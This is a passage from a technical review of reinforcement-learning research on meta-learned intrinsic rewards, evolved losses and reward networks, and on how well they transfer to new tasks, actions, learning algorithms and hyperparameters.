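Pappalardo and colleagues first ran three single-class experiments, on reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. Each used 50 variations for the search and 50 others for the test. After 4,000 steps of experience, learners trained on the intrinsic reward succeeded substantially more often than those trained on the sparse or shaped reward. Learners trained on the sparse reward alone made little or no progress. Success was no lower on the test variations than on those used in the search. The paper shows the success rates as graphs without stating percentages.

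The gain therefore held at new positions. Because both sets of 50 come from the same distribution, this result mostly rules out the possibility that the network had overfitted to the specific positions used in the search. It provides little evidence about positions outside the usual range.

The three classes also differ in what the network observes. For the door and the button, the observation includes the object's position, so the network could reward movement towards it from the first episode. In the reaching task, the observation leaves out the goal's position, so the network can infer it only from which attempts succeed.

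The shaped reward is a much stronger comparison than the sparse one, because it gives the learner information about its progress towards a goal it can't see. But training one reward network took at least 36 million steps of experience, compared with 6,000 for each learner. The outer loop continued until at least 200 updates had passed without appreciable improvement, and each update used 30 lifetimes.

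The search had also adapted the network to lifetimes with exactly two policy updates, while the shaped reward was not adapted to them and might catch up if the learner had more time. The learners did use the same PPO settings whichever reward they trained on. Pappalardo and colleagues also picked the three classes arbitrarily, except that they required the shaped reward to produce some progress within a lifetime, so the comparison leaves out classes too difficult for that.

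#### New kinds of task

ML10, a larger MetaWorld set, has ten classes for the search and five others for the test, with 50 variations of each. Pappalardo and colleagues now used one network for all ten training classes, and rescaled the outer loop's rewards within each class so that the classes would carry similar weight.

The five test classes differ in how similar they are to the training classes. The table pairs each test class with the most similar of the ten training classes. These pairings are not from the paper.

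| Test class | Nearest training class | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Close a door | Open a door | Opposite movement |
| Open a drawer | Close a drawer | Opposite movement |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | Sweep a puck off the table | Different destination |
| Place a puck on a shelf | Pick up a puck and place it at a goal | Shelf as the destination |
| Pull a lever down | No close relative | New object and movement |

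Success was considerably lower on the five new classes than on the ten training classes, although it had held up well under new positions. Learners still improved on their random starting policies, so the reward network remained somewhat useful.

It is unclear how much of the benefit disappeared. Pappalardo and colleagues did not train the same learner on the task reward alone in ML10, so there is no baseline to subtract. They also did not repeat the search on the five test classes, so some of the drop could come from the new classes being harder. But in the single-class experiments, learners had picked up almost nothing from the sparse reward. If the same is true in ML10, even a small improvement over random behaviour would mean that the intrinsic reward kept some of its value.

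The opposite movements in the table suggest one way the reward could have failed. A network that has learned to reward pushing a drawer shut may also reward pushing when the arm should open a closed drawer. The sparse reward provides no positive evidence against pushing until the arm happens to open the drawer, and with only two policy updates, the learner has little time to recover. Testing this explanation would require separate intrinsic rewards for each class, but the published curves combine all five.

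The test has 250 variations, but the sample size for judging how the reward does on new classes of task is five. The search also used only ten classes.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward. MAML, which they used in a simplified form, learns initial policy parameters that should need only a few gradient updates on a new task. RL² learns a recurrent policy whose memory persists across episodes, so it can adapt to a new task without changing its weights. Both methods produced sensible behaviour from the first episode, which no reward can do for a learner whose policy starts out random. MAML also generalised to some extent to the new classes. Neither method improved much with more experience, except for MAML on the reaching task.

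### Moving a loss instead of a reward

PPO combines the learned rewards from successive steps with an estimate of future return to compute each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Pappalardo and colleagues also trained a network to output the advantage directly. This network scores each step separately, whereas a learned reward also contributes to the advantages of earlier actions.

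The learned advantages worked slightly better than the learned rewards, but the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten training classes of ML10. On the five new classes, performance was again well below that on the training classes. Replacing more of the learning algorithm therefore improved results on the tasks used in the search but had no demonstrable benefit on new kinds of task.

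Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, replaced still more of it. They searched for a loss function, the quantity that the learner tries to reduce by changing its policy. To see how this differs from a reward, consider a policy that draws a one-dimensional action $a_t$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s_t)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The usual policy-gradient loss, and the direction in which it pushes the mean at step $t$, are

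$$L=-\sum_t A_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu(s_t)}=A_t\,\frac{a_t-\mu(s_t)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The reward affects the policy update only through the number $A_t$, which can push the mean towards or away from the action the agent tried, with more or less force. A learned loss takes the policy's output as an input and can have any slope with respect to it. It can therefore push the policy towards an action the agent has not tried, and it also determines the size of each update. In principle, a loss can store much of what a policy stores, even though the policy it trains begins with random weights.

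The loss of Houthooft and colleagues is a small network that takes the agent's most recent 512 or 1,024 steps as input. An evolution strategy adjusts the network over 5,000 rounds. Each round uses 64 versions of the loss to train four new agents per version on randomly drawn tasks, then scores the versions by the agents' final returns. The full search takes 1.28 million agent lifetimes. For the first 500 rounds, agents train on a mixture of the learned loss and an ordinary policy-gradient loss, with the policy-gradient share falling steadily to zero.

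Houthooft and colleagues tested the loss on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a walker whose gravity, friction, mass and limb thickness varied between tasks. On new tasks from the same distributions, agents trained with the loss learned faster than agents trained with PPO and reached higher returns. In several of these experiments, the loss had no access to the task reward. The researchers acknowledge that PPO was a somewhat weak baseline. They had tuned it only moderately, and it works poorly with so few steps per update.

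#### Goals on the other side

In a more demanding test, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, had to walk to a goal. All goals were to the ant's right during the search and to its left in the test. The learner and the format of its observations stayed the same, but every test goal was outside the range of goals used in the search. The MetaWorld experiments with new positions had no such change.

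For goals on the right, RL² agents succeeded almost immediately. The evolved loss trained agents from random weights to the same final performance in 8,192 steps, and MAML agents did about as well after one update based on the same number of steps. For goals on the left, RL² agents kept walking to the right, though more slowly. MAML agents also went the wrong way after one update. After ten updates, which required 81,920 steps, they did better than RL² agents but were still learning far more slowly than agents trained with the evolved loss, who quickly learned to reach the goals. Their paths show them trying several directions, including away from the goal, before settling on the correct one.

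So the loss had not merely stored an instruction to walk right, although it could have. This is probably because it received the goal's location as an input. A rule that strengthens movement towards that location works on either side, whereas a policy trained only to go right has to unlearn that behaviour. Houthooft and colleagues did not repeat the test without that input. In the MetaWorld experiments, the goals were hidden from the reward network, so its failure on new classes and the ant's success are not evidence that a loss transfers better than a reward.

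The ant test is unusual in that results for goals on the right can also serve as reference points for goals on the left. PPO has no earlier training that could favour one side, so its performance on the right also serves as the task-only baseline on the left. The ant's body and the floor are roughly symmetrical, so a loss evolved for goals on the left should do about as well there as the existing loss does on the right. The existing loss's score on the right can therefore be used to estimate the result of a second search, run with goals on the left.

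#### What else the loss depends on

A loss may depend more closely on the learner than a reward does, because it controls the size and direction of updates. After the search, Houthooft and colleagues varied the number of layers in the walker's policy network, their width and their activation function. The evolved loss still trained the altered networks to walk, but not as well as it trained the network used in the search.

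Longer training caused a more serious failure. The search for the hopper's loss had used lifetimes of 128 policy updates. When training continued to 1,536 updates, performance began to decline after the first 128 and eventually collapsed. The evolution strategy had never evaluated the loss on agents trained for that long. Houthooft and colleagues then changed the search so that agents started from policies saved in earlier rounds, and agents trained with the new loss kept learning beyond 128 updates.

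## Rewards learned over many lifetimes and given to different agents

A learned loss controls how the learner changes its policy at every update. With an intrinsic reward, the learner's own algorithm determines those changes, so the reward should depend less than a learned loss on which learner it trains. Zheng and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. They learned intrinsic rewards over many lifetimes, then gave one to new agents that had different actions or a different learning algorithm. The reward network's parameters stayed fixed and each new agent started from random weights, so the experiments tested transfer of the reward.

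### Five policy updates and an estimate of the rest

The reward network treats the grid as a small image. Two layers extract features and pass them to an LSTM with 64 units, the recurrent layer that holds the network's memory of the lifetime. An arctangent applied to the output keeps every reward between about −1.57 and 1.57.

The agent's policy chooses an action from the current state alone, so the agent can keep information from earlier episodes only in its weights. The reward network, by contrast, can store an object's value from the first episode, such as 0.2, and use it to set the agent's rewards in the tenth.

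In Random ABC, one of the grid worlds, the agent takes four steps, the reward network assigns a reward to each, and an actor-critic algorithm updates the policy. After five such updates, the outer loop adjusts the reward network. It uses the meta-gradient to calculate how the rewards used in each update changed later policies, and whether those policies earned more task reward. The agent then continues from its current weights until its lifetime ends, when a new agent with random weights replaces it.

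Five updates cover just 20 steps in Random ABC, where a lifetime can last 500. In Key-Box, the largest of the grid worlds, they cover 80 steps out of as many as 500,000. Zheng and colleagues estimate the task return that comes later with a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$:

$$G^{\text{life}}_t\;\approx\;r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n}).$$

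The sum contains the task rewards from the next $n$ steps. The last term estimates the return from then until the end of the lifetime, given the history $\tau_{t+n}$ up to that point. The value function learns by moving its earlier estimates towards values computed with this formula. It doesn't receive the agent's weights, so it has to infer from the history how much the agent has learned.

The value function lets the search favour an episode that goes badly but provides useful information. Random ABC has a single room of five by five squares with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps. Each object's reward is set at random for each lifetime and stays fixed within it. The reward is between −1 and 1 for object A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C.

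An agent that always goes to C earns an average of 0.25 per episode. If it tries A first, it earns 0 on average in that episode and may lose as much as 1. After trying both A and C, it can choose the better one in the remaining 48 episodes and earn an average of about 0.40 in each. Over its lifetime, it collects about 19 instead of 12.5. The paper doesn't give these averages, but they follow from the ranges. A search that counted only the current episode's return would penalise a reward for sending the agent to an A worth −0.8. With the lifetime value function, the search also counts the better choices that follow.

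Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and adjusted the reward network 200,000 times. In Random ABC, this comes to about 256 million steps, or at least half a million lifetimes. Only the search for a reward function uses the value function, so a new agent receives just the reward network.

### What the reward networks learned

Zheng and colleagues designed four settings, each with a regularity that a reward could exploit, and searched for a separate reward in each one.

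| Setting | Episodes per lifetime | Step limit per episode | What the agent has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | Where the invisible goal is |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | Which object is worth most |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | That boxes need a key, and which box is worth most |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | Which object is currently worth most |

Empty Rooms has four connected rooms, and the agent starts every episode in the centre of the top-left one. The goal is a single square that stays the same for a lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to the goal without exploring further. New agents learned more efficiently with this reward than with the task reward, either alone or with an added bonus for rarely visited squares. The bonus kept encouraging the agent to explore even after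 it had found the goal.

In Random ABC, the reward encouraged the agent to try A and C in the first few episodes and then return to the better one. It discouraged visits to B throughout. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. If the agent went to A or C in the first episode, the reward favoured the other in the second. By the third episode, it favoured A in either case.

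In Key-Box, the three rewards are inside boxes that the agent can open only after picking up a key, which is worth nothing itself. The agent, key and boxes start in new positions in every episode, so there are more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, whereas agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward had captured the need for the key, which was the same in all lifetimes.

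In Non-stationary ABC, A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes, while B is always worth −0.5. A few episodes before a swap, the reward network started giving negative rewards for behaviour that was still the best. This made the agent's policy more random, so it adapted quickly when the values changed. Nothing in the grid signals a coming swap, so the network must have used its memory to track time in some way.

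The baselines in these comparisons had no access to knowledge from earlier lifetimes. An agent with the task reward has to discover the key itself, while the learned reward comes from a search in which the key was always necessary. The results therefore show that a reward can store such knowledge, but they are little evidence of whether the search is worth doing. Random ABC has a stronger baseline, a hand-written strategy that visits A, then C, and then always goes to the better of the two. Agents with the learned reward performed almost as well as this strategy.

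Zheng and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Performance was much worse when the reward network received only the current step instead of the lifetime's history. This makes sense because every setting requires information from the past, such as which squares the agent has visited or what A was worth. Maximizing return over a single episode instead of a lifetime gave worse results in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. Empty Rooms may be the exception because exploration there can lead the agent to the goal within the same episode.

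### New actions and a new learning algorithm

Zheng and colleagues ran all three tests with different agents in Random ABC. In the first they reversed left and right as well as up and down, in the second they added four diagonal moves to the original four actions, and in the third they replaced the actor-critic learner with Q-learning. The learned reward helped the new agents in all three tests. The paper shows the results as learning curves without stating percentages, so it is hard to calculate what share of the gain remained after each change.

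For the reversed actions, a simple argument shows what to expect. Suppose the reward depends on the states the agent visits and the task rewards it receives, but not on the actions themselves. A policy network has one output for each action, and its random initial weights do not systematically favour any of them. Connecting the "left" output to a move to the right therefore has the same effect as renaming two outputs before training. Renaming them doesn't change how fast the agent learns, so the expected lifetime return is exactly the same as before:

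$$J_{\text{reversed}}(\eta)=J_{\text{original}}(\eta).$$

A reward that ignores actions must pass this test, even if it would handle other changes badly. The test is still useful, because a large drop would have shown that the reward network's rewards depended on particular actions. Since the equation holds for every $\eta$, the best reward for the original actions is also the best for the reversed ones, and the search does not need to be repeated.

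The diagonal moves are a more substantial change, because they let the agent go directly between squares that used to be two moves apart, a step the reward network had never processed during the search. They make the task easier by shortening the walk between opposite corners from eight steps to four, but also harder by doubling the number of actions the agent has to try. An agent with eight actions could therefore do better or worse than the original agent for reasons unrelated to the reward. Measuring how much of the reward's benefit remained would require a task-only baseline with eight actions and a reward from a new search with eight actions. Zheng and colleagues do not report such a search.

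The Q-learning comparison included a task-only baseline, a Q-learner trained on the task reward. The result is more surprising than the one with reversed actions, because the search had adapted the reward to how an actor-critic agent learns. In Random ABC, the agent has to change its behaviour quickly, going to A in one episode and C in the next. A reward just strong enough to make an actor-critic agent switch might have been too weak or too strong for a Q-learner.

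The reward network's memory may explain why this did not prevent learning. If the Q-learner takes longer to reach C, the history shows that it hasn't been there yet, and the network can keep encouraging it. A fixed reward could not adjust to the learner's pace. Zheng and colleagues could have tested this explanation by giving the Q-learner the version of the reward network without a history, but they did not. They also do not publish the Q-learner's settings or how they chose them, so it is unclear how much tuning the result required.

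Success in Random ABC doesn't guarantee that the reward from Non-stationary ABC would also work with Q-learning. That reward prepares the agent for a change by making its policy more random. Negative rewards can do this in an actor-critic agent by making its action probabilities more even. But a Q-learner that acts at random with a fixed probability $\epsilon$ doesn't become more random when its value estimates fall. Apart from these random actions, it keeps choosing the same action until another has a higher estimate.

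### Whether the reward network reads actions

Zheng and colleagues say the intrinsic reward succeeds with new actions because it is assigned to changes of state, not to actions. Their formal definition allows the reward to depend on actions too, since it gives the reward network the full lifetime history, including every action. The published code passes the agent's recorded experience, including actions, to a function that computes the rewards, but omits the body of that function. The list of layers includes no separate input for actions, but it also includes none for task rewards or episode endings, which the network must receive in some form.

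In a patent on the method, *Reinforcement learning using meta-learned intrinsic rewards*, Zheng, Oh and Baveja (2025) describe the rewards as "based upon the actions taken by the agent". This would be true of both a network that reads the actions and one that reads only the states they lead to.

The question matters most for the diagonal moves, because a network with one input for each of the four original actions has no input for them. Zheng and colleagues could have given the network zeros for diagonal moves, or included four spare inputs from the start, whose connections would have remained untrained. The problem would not arise if the network did not take actions as input. The paper does not state which of these applies.

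Even a network that received the actions might have learned to ignore them. If moves always succeed, two successive states show which way the agent went, except when it walked into a wall, so the action adds almost no information. The search therefore does little to encourage a reward that depends on the action, but it does nothing to discourage one either, because "left" always meant left during the search. The good result with reversed actions suggests that any such dependence was weak in Random ABC, but it may be stronger in the other three reward networks.

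Zou, Ren and colleagues removed this uncertainty in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (2021) by learning a potential $\Phi(s)$ that depends only on the state and using it for potential-based shaping. If a new agent has different actions, the potential stays fixed and the agent learns from scratch with the resulting bonus, even if the old actions were discrete and the new ones are continuous.

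Zou and colleagues train the potential to approximate $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return that an agent can get from state $s$. If it matched $V^*$ exactly, the expected reward for action $a$, including the bonus, would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^*(s')\big]-V^*(s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)\le 0,$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return after taking that action. The best actions would get exactly zero and all others less, so the agent could find the best policy by looking just one step ahead.

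But $V^*$ depends on what the actions can do, even though it doesn't take an action as input. Diagonal moves bring every object closer, which changes the correct values. The old potential would then be slightly wrong, although the shaping formula would still leave the best policy unchanged. Removing actions from a reward's inputs therefore protects it against renaming the actions, but not necessarily against changing what the agent can do.

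Zou and colleagues report that their method outperformed the rewards of Zheng's group on distributions of tasks. The difference may come partly from the learner, because Zou's agents used a form of Q-learning that reuses old experience, while Zheng's method was built on a learner that doesn't.

### Comparison with transferred policies

Zheng and colleagues also compared their reward with MAML and RL², two policy-transfer methods that learned from the same kind of task distribution as the reward.

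With one update per task, MAML looks for the initial policy weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss after the update:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[L_i(\theta_i')\big],\qquad \theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$, which is low when the policy earns a high return, and $\theta_i'$ are the weights after adaptation. MAML replaces the random starting policy with a learned one and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged.

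An RL² policy keeps its weights fixed and adapts through its LSTM's memory, which can hold facts such as the value of an object the agent has already tried.

When nothing changed between search and test, RL² did better than the learned reward. Both RL² and MAML performed well from the first episodes because their policies could already move around the grid and reach objects. An agent with the learned reward started from random behaviour, but it overtook MAML and eventually performed about as well as RL².

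This ranking is unsurprising because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the reward method can be seen as a restricted form of RL². In RL², the search can freely shape how experience changes the LSTM's memory and how that memory affects behaviour. In the reward method, experience affects behaviour only through policy-gradient updates to the policy's weights, and the search can influence those updates only through the rewards. This restriction lowers performance under familiar conditions but lets researchers keep the reward and replace everything else.

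MAML and RL² both did poorly when the actions were reversed. An RL² policy that had learned to approach an object on its left by choosing "left" now moved away from it. Zheng and colleagues could not apply either method to agents with diagonal moves, because the transferred policies have only four outputs, or to Q-learners, which need value estimates that neither method provides.

### The argument about "what" and "how"

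Zheng and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing rewards, which specify what to achieve, from policies, which specify how to act. In their view, a reward affects behaviour more slowly than a policy does, but it can remain useful to an agent with different actions or a different learning algorithm. They expect the best place to store knowledge to depend on which knowledge a task requires, and do not claim that rewards are better in general.

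The comparison with RL² supports the claim that rewards act more slowly, and the difference matters more when lifetimes are short. An agent that lived for only three episodes of Random ABC would hardly have time to learn from any reward, while an RL² policy could have tried A and C and gone back to the better one.

A learned reward may contain more than knowledge about what to achieve. In Key-Box, the key is useful only for opening a box, so a reward that directs the agent to the key contains part of the method for reaching the goal. In Non-stationary ABC, the negative rewards before an exchange affect how the agent learns by making its policy more random, and they do not direct it to any goal. The first kind of knowledge could fail to transfer if boxes no longer needed a key, and the second if the agent used a different learning algorithm.

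A reward can also depend on specific actions. The Atari reward network in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* gives each action its own reward, so it contains the same kind of information as a policy. Conversely, a policy that only chose which object to visit could still work after a reversal if a separate part of the agent relearned the individual moves. The result of a transfer therefore depends on which inputs and outputs the transferred component uses.

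The policies' failure also depends on what they encountered during training. The four actions had the same meanings in every training lifetime, so RL² gained nothing by checking what an action did. If the actions had been reversed in half of the training lifetimes, an RL² policy could have learned to test one move at the start and act on the result. Zheng and colleagues did not try this.

But the search for the reward also used fixed actions, so the comparison was fair in this respect. A new agent learns what its own actions do, so the search for the reward does not have to cover every possible set of actions. This is the strongest part of the argument, because designers often can't list in advance all the agents that may later use a reward.

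### How large the changes were

In the published abstract, Zheng and colleagues claim that learned rewards can generalise to "changes in the dynamics of the environment", and Zheng (2022) repeats the claim in the abstract of a doctoral dissertation. In reinforcement learning, the dynamics are the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Reversing the actions or adding new ones changes these probabilities, so the claim is technically correct. But many readers would take it to include changes such as slippery floors, moved walls or objects that work differently, which the experiments did not include.

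The two changes to the actions also differ in how much they alter the environment. After the reversal, the agent can reach the same neighbouring squares as before, but through different actions. Only the diagonal moves make new steps possible. The evidence about changed dynamics, meaning changes in what can happen in the environment, therefore comes from one modification to a room of 25 squares.

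Zheng and colleagues could have run a stronger test in Key-Box by letting the boxes open without the key and giving the old reward to new agents. If the reward still favoured the key, agents would make an unnecessary detour in every episode, and the lost return would show how much the outdated knowledge hurts performance. In their conference presentation, they named the use of toy domains as a limitation and proposed learning rewards in much richer environments.

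### Predicted failures when the task's regularities change

Zheng and colleagues expect a reward to transfer to new actions "as long as the goal remains the same". Their tests met this condition. In Random ABC, for example, B was never worth more than C, whatever actions the agent had. The three predictions below are about what happens when such regularities change. They follow from the behaviour the rewards encouraged during training, and Zheng and colleagues did not test them.

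#### A second goal in Empty Rooms

The reward from Empty Rooms stops encouraging exploration once the agent has found the goal, because every training lifetime had exactly one goal. A new version might have two goals in random squares, one worth 1 and the other worth 5, with the episode ending when the agent reaches either. The agent would then probably settle on whichever goal it finds first.

Agents are equally likely to find either goal first, so those that settled on the first one would earn an average of 3 per successful episode, although 5 is available. A bonus for rarely visited squares would keep encouraging exploration and might lead the agent to the better goal, even though the same bonus did worse in the original task. The prediction would be wrong if agents with the learned reward kept exploring after finding the goal worth 1.

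#### A valuable object B

In Random ABC, the reward discourages the agent from going to B, and it is predicted to keep doing so if B becomes worth 1 in every episode. An agent that chose only between A and C would earn at most about 0.40 per episode on average, compared with 1 for going to B.

The agent might still reach B by chance in an early episode, when its behaviour is mostly random. The history would then show a task reward of 1 after a visit to B. A network that had learned a general rule, such as "return to whatever gave the most reward", would start to encourage visits to B. But the search did not select for applying such a rule to B, because returning to B was never the best choice, whatever reward it had given. A network that had learned to respond only to the values of A and C would have done equally well in the search.

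An agent trained on the task reward would have no such bias against B, and a few chance visits could teach it to return. The learned reward could therefore do worse than the task-only baseline, and the surviving share of the gain would then be negative. An agent trained on the learned reward can't correct the bias, because it learns only from the intrinsic reward, and the task reward reaches it only through the reward network.

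#### A different interval between exchanges

The reward from Non-stationary ABC makes the agent's behaviour more random shortly before the values of A and C are due to change. If the values changed every 400 episodes instead of every 250, the agent should still become less reliable shortly before episode 250, even though no change was coming, and be less prepared for the real change at episode 400.

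This experiment could also show how the network keeps track of time. If it counts from the start of the lifetime, it should give further false warnings near episodes 500 and 750. If it restarts the count after each exchange, the next false warning should come near episode 650, which is 250 episodes after the exchange at 400. A later section covers the separate problem of lifetimes longer than those in the search.

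A false warning should be less harmful than a wrong judgement about B. If the agent leaves the better object for a few episodes and tries the other one, it receives −1. The reward network can use this as evidence that the values have not changed and encourage the agent to go back. But an agent that stays away from B never produces the evidence that would correct the reward.

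## Reward networks and hand-tuned rewards under other learning algorithms

Zheng and colleagues changed the learning algorithm only once, in a room of 25 squares. Two later studies tried more algorithms and seem to disagree. *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues, 2022) found that learned rewards could speed up training even with an algorithm the search had not used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that rewards that work well with one algorithm or setting often work badly with another. In the second study, some rewards came from a fixed grid of values and people wrote the rest by hand, so its results are about fitting a reward to a learner in general, not specifically about automatic search.

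Learners can differ in their algorithm (the rule for updating the policy), their hyperparameters (such as the learning rate), or their network architecture. Many tests change more than one of these at a time.

### Four forms of reward network

The outer loop of Ferreira and colleagues is an evolution strategy. In each of 50 rounds, it makes $n=16$ candidates by adding random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the reward network's parameters $\psi$, trains new agents on the candidates, and gives each candidate a score $F_i$. It then updates the parameters by

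$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The parameters move furthest in the directions that scored best. The update uses only scores, so the same search can run with any learning algorithm.

A candidate scores well if agents learn quickly from it. The search minimises

$$n_{\text{tr}}+100\,\max(0,\;C_{\text{sol}}-C_{\text{fin}}),$$

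where $n_{\text{tr}}$ is the number of training steps the agent needed, $C_{\text{fin}}$ is its final task return and $C_{\text{sol}}$ is the return that counts as solving the task. An agent that stops 10 points short after 3,000 steps costs as much as one that solves the task in 4,000.

The network computes a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state. Ferreira and colleagues tried four ways of turning this number into a reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, two that add to the task reward $r$ and two that replace it.

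| Form | Reward for the learner |
|---|---|
| Additive, potential-based | $r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ |
| Exclusive, potential-based | $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ |
| Additive, not potential-based | $r+\Phi(s')$ |
| Exclusive, not potential-based | $\Phi(s')$ |

The first form is the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, which leaves the best policy unchanged because the bonuses cancel over an episode. The same cancellation hurts the second form, which omits $r$. Its discounted total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the first and last states and the episode's length. If the potential were zero in every final state, all policies would earn the same total from a given starting state. This may be why the second form failed more often than the others, though Ferreira and colleagues suggest only that a search without the task reward is harder.

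The third form has no guarantee, because its bonuses add up along the whole route and could make a detour worthwhile. Still, it never failed completely and often did better than the first form. Ferreira and colleagues compare it to the first form without discounting, but the comparison is loose because the undiscounted first form would still subtract $\Phi(s)$.

### Tests with unseen agents

Ferreira and colleagues ran separate searches on four tasks, using three learning algorithms in total. In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid beside a row of ten cliff squares. Each move gives a reward of −1, and falling gives −100 and ends the episode. The search used Q-learning, and the new agents used SARSA, which differs in one term. It replaces $\max_b Q(s',b)$, the highest estimate in the next state, with $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, even if that action is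 random.

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The search used DDQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, and the new agents used Dueling DDQN. This mainly changes the architecture, because Dueling DDQN learns by the same rule but splits the network's last layers into an estimate for the state and one for each action. For the other two tasks, MountainCarContinuous (a car has to get up a hill) and HalfCheetah (a simulated body runs), the search used TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that reuses stored experience, and the new agents used PPO, which learns only from fresh experience.

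Ferreira and colleagues trained ten agents on each of ten reward networks, except in HalfCheetah, where they trained five agents on each of five. They plot the results of these transfers as learning curves and give no percentages. They call the speedups from the two additive forms significant in Cliff Walking and CartPole and moderate in MountainCarContinuous. In HalfCheetah, the additive forms brought either faster learning or higher final performance. The baselines included the same algorithm with the task reward alone and with a curiosity bonus for badly predicted events.

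In Cliff Walking and CartPole, some forms of reward network first taught the new agents good policies and then made them worse. Ferreira and colleagues could not explain the decline and suggest stopping the training early. In Cliff Walking, part of the cause may lie in the learner's settings. Both algorithms had a learning rate of 1, so each update replaced the old estimate completely, and a discount factor of 0.8. Suppose a SARSA agent has fallen from a square before, so that its estimate for stepping down there is −100. If it walks to that square again and happens to step down at random, its estimate for the perfectly good move that brought it there becomes

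$$-1+0.8\times(-100)=-81.$$

Even wandering forever is worth no less than −5, so the agent will avoid that move from then on. A Q-learning agent would instead use the value of the best action on the square and keep its good estimate. These figures leave out the learned bonus, which can increase the danger. In its first form, the bonus tended to keep agents in the row next to the cliff, which shortened their search for the goal. The difference between learning rules would not explain the decline in CartPole, where the rule stayed the same.

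### Changed settings

Ferreira and colleagues also tested the original algorithms with randomly drawn hyperparameters. For Q-learning, they varied the learning rate and the discount factor, each between 0.1 and 1. For DDQN and TD3, they varied the learning rate, the number of steps per update, and the width and depth of the network, so these tests changed both hyperparameters and architecture. The reward networks did not seem overfitted to particular settings.

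The change was larger than this description suggests. DDQN's learning rate was 0.003 during the search, but ranged from 0.000083 to 0.00075 in the random settings. Even the tests that Ferreira and colleagues describe as using the same agents had a default rate of 0.00025, a twelfth of the rate in the search. For TD3, the default was a tenth of the search rate. The rewards therefore trained agents under settings well outside those the search had used to score them.

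### Results for whole synthetic environments

Ferreira and colleagues give exact figures for another experiment, in which the learned network replaces the whole environment and outputs the next state as well as the reward. Agents train only in this synthetic environment and are then tested in the real one. These results do not measure how well a reward transfers, because the agent also learns from generated states.

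The searches used DDQN on CartPole and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The table gives the average number of training steps.

| Task and new agent | Synthetic environment | Real environment |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DDQN | 6,818 | 16,887 |
| CartPole, Dueling DDQN | 6,781 | 12,745 |
| CartPole, TD3, five selected environments | 6,287 | 17,874 |
| Acrobot, Dueling DDQN | 18,376 | 29,531 |
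| Acrobot, TD3, five selected environments | 14,408 | 80,837 |

Transfer to Dueling DDQN succeeded on both tasks. Transfer to a discrete-action version of TD3 had limited success until Ferreira and colleagues selected five of the 40 CartPole environments for how well they trained TD3 agents. Agents trained in those five averaged a return of 187, compared with 152 for agents trained in the real environment. Because the selection relied on TD3 results, the figures show that some environments suit TD3, but not that one could have identified them beforehand. On Acrobot, many TD3 runs failed even with selected environments, and the average return was −343; the task counts as solved at −100.

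### Thousands of rewards in Hungry-Thirsty

Booth and colleagues returned to the Hungry-Thirsty grid world, with episodes of 200 steps instead of one long life. A reward is again four numbers, listed in this section in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. Each number came from a set of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196.

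They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and separately with learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. Only hyperparameters changed in these experiments.

With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], performance depended heavily on the discount factor. Over 1,000 further runs, agents were free of hunger for about 94,000 of their 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with 0.99. A likely cause is the constant penalty of 1 per step. Discounted and summed over endless steps, this penalty comes to −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If the agent's value estimates start near zero, they have much further to fall at 0.99, so the agent may keep trying unfamiliar actions long after it has found the food.

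The best reward was also different for every setting. With a discount factor of 0.99, it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which has no thirst penalty, although Singh and colleagues had found one useful in the original version. In 16 of 18 comparisons, a setting's best reward did significantly better in that setting than one of the top three rewards from another setting.

Booth and colleagues then compared the complete rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.04 and 0.12 for the changes in discount factor and learning rate. For discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 it was 0.07, which means that two rewards keep their order only about 53 or 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

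#### Different algorithms

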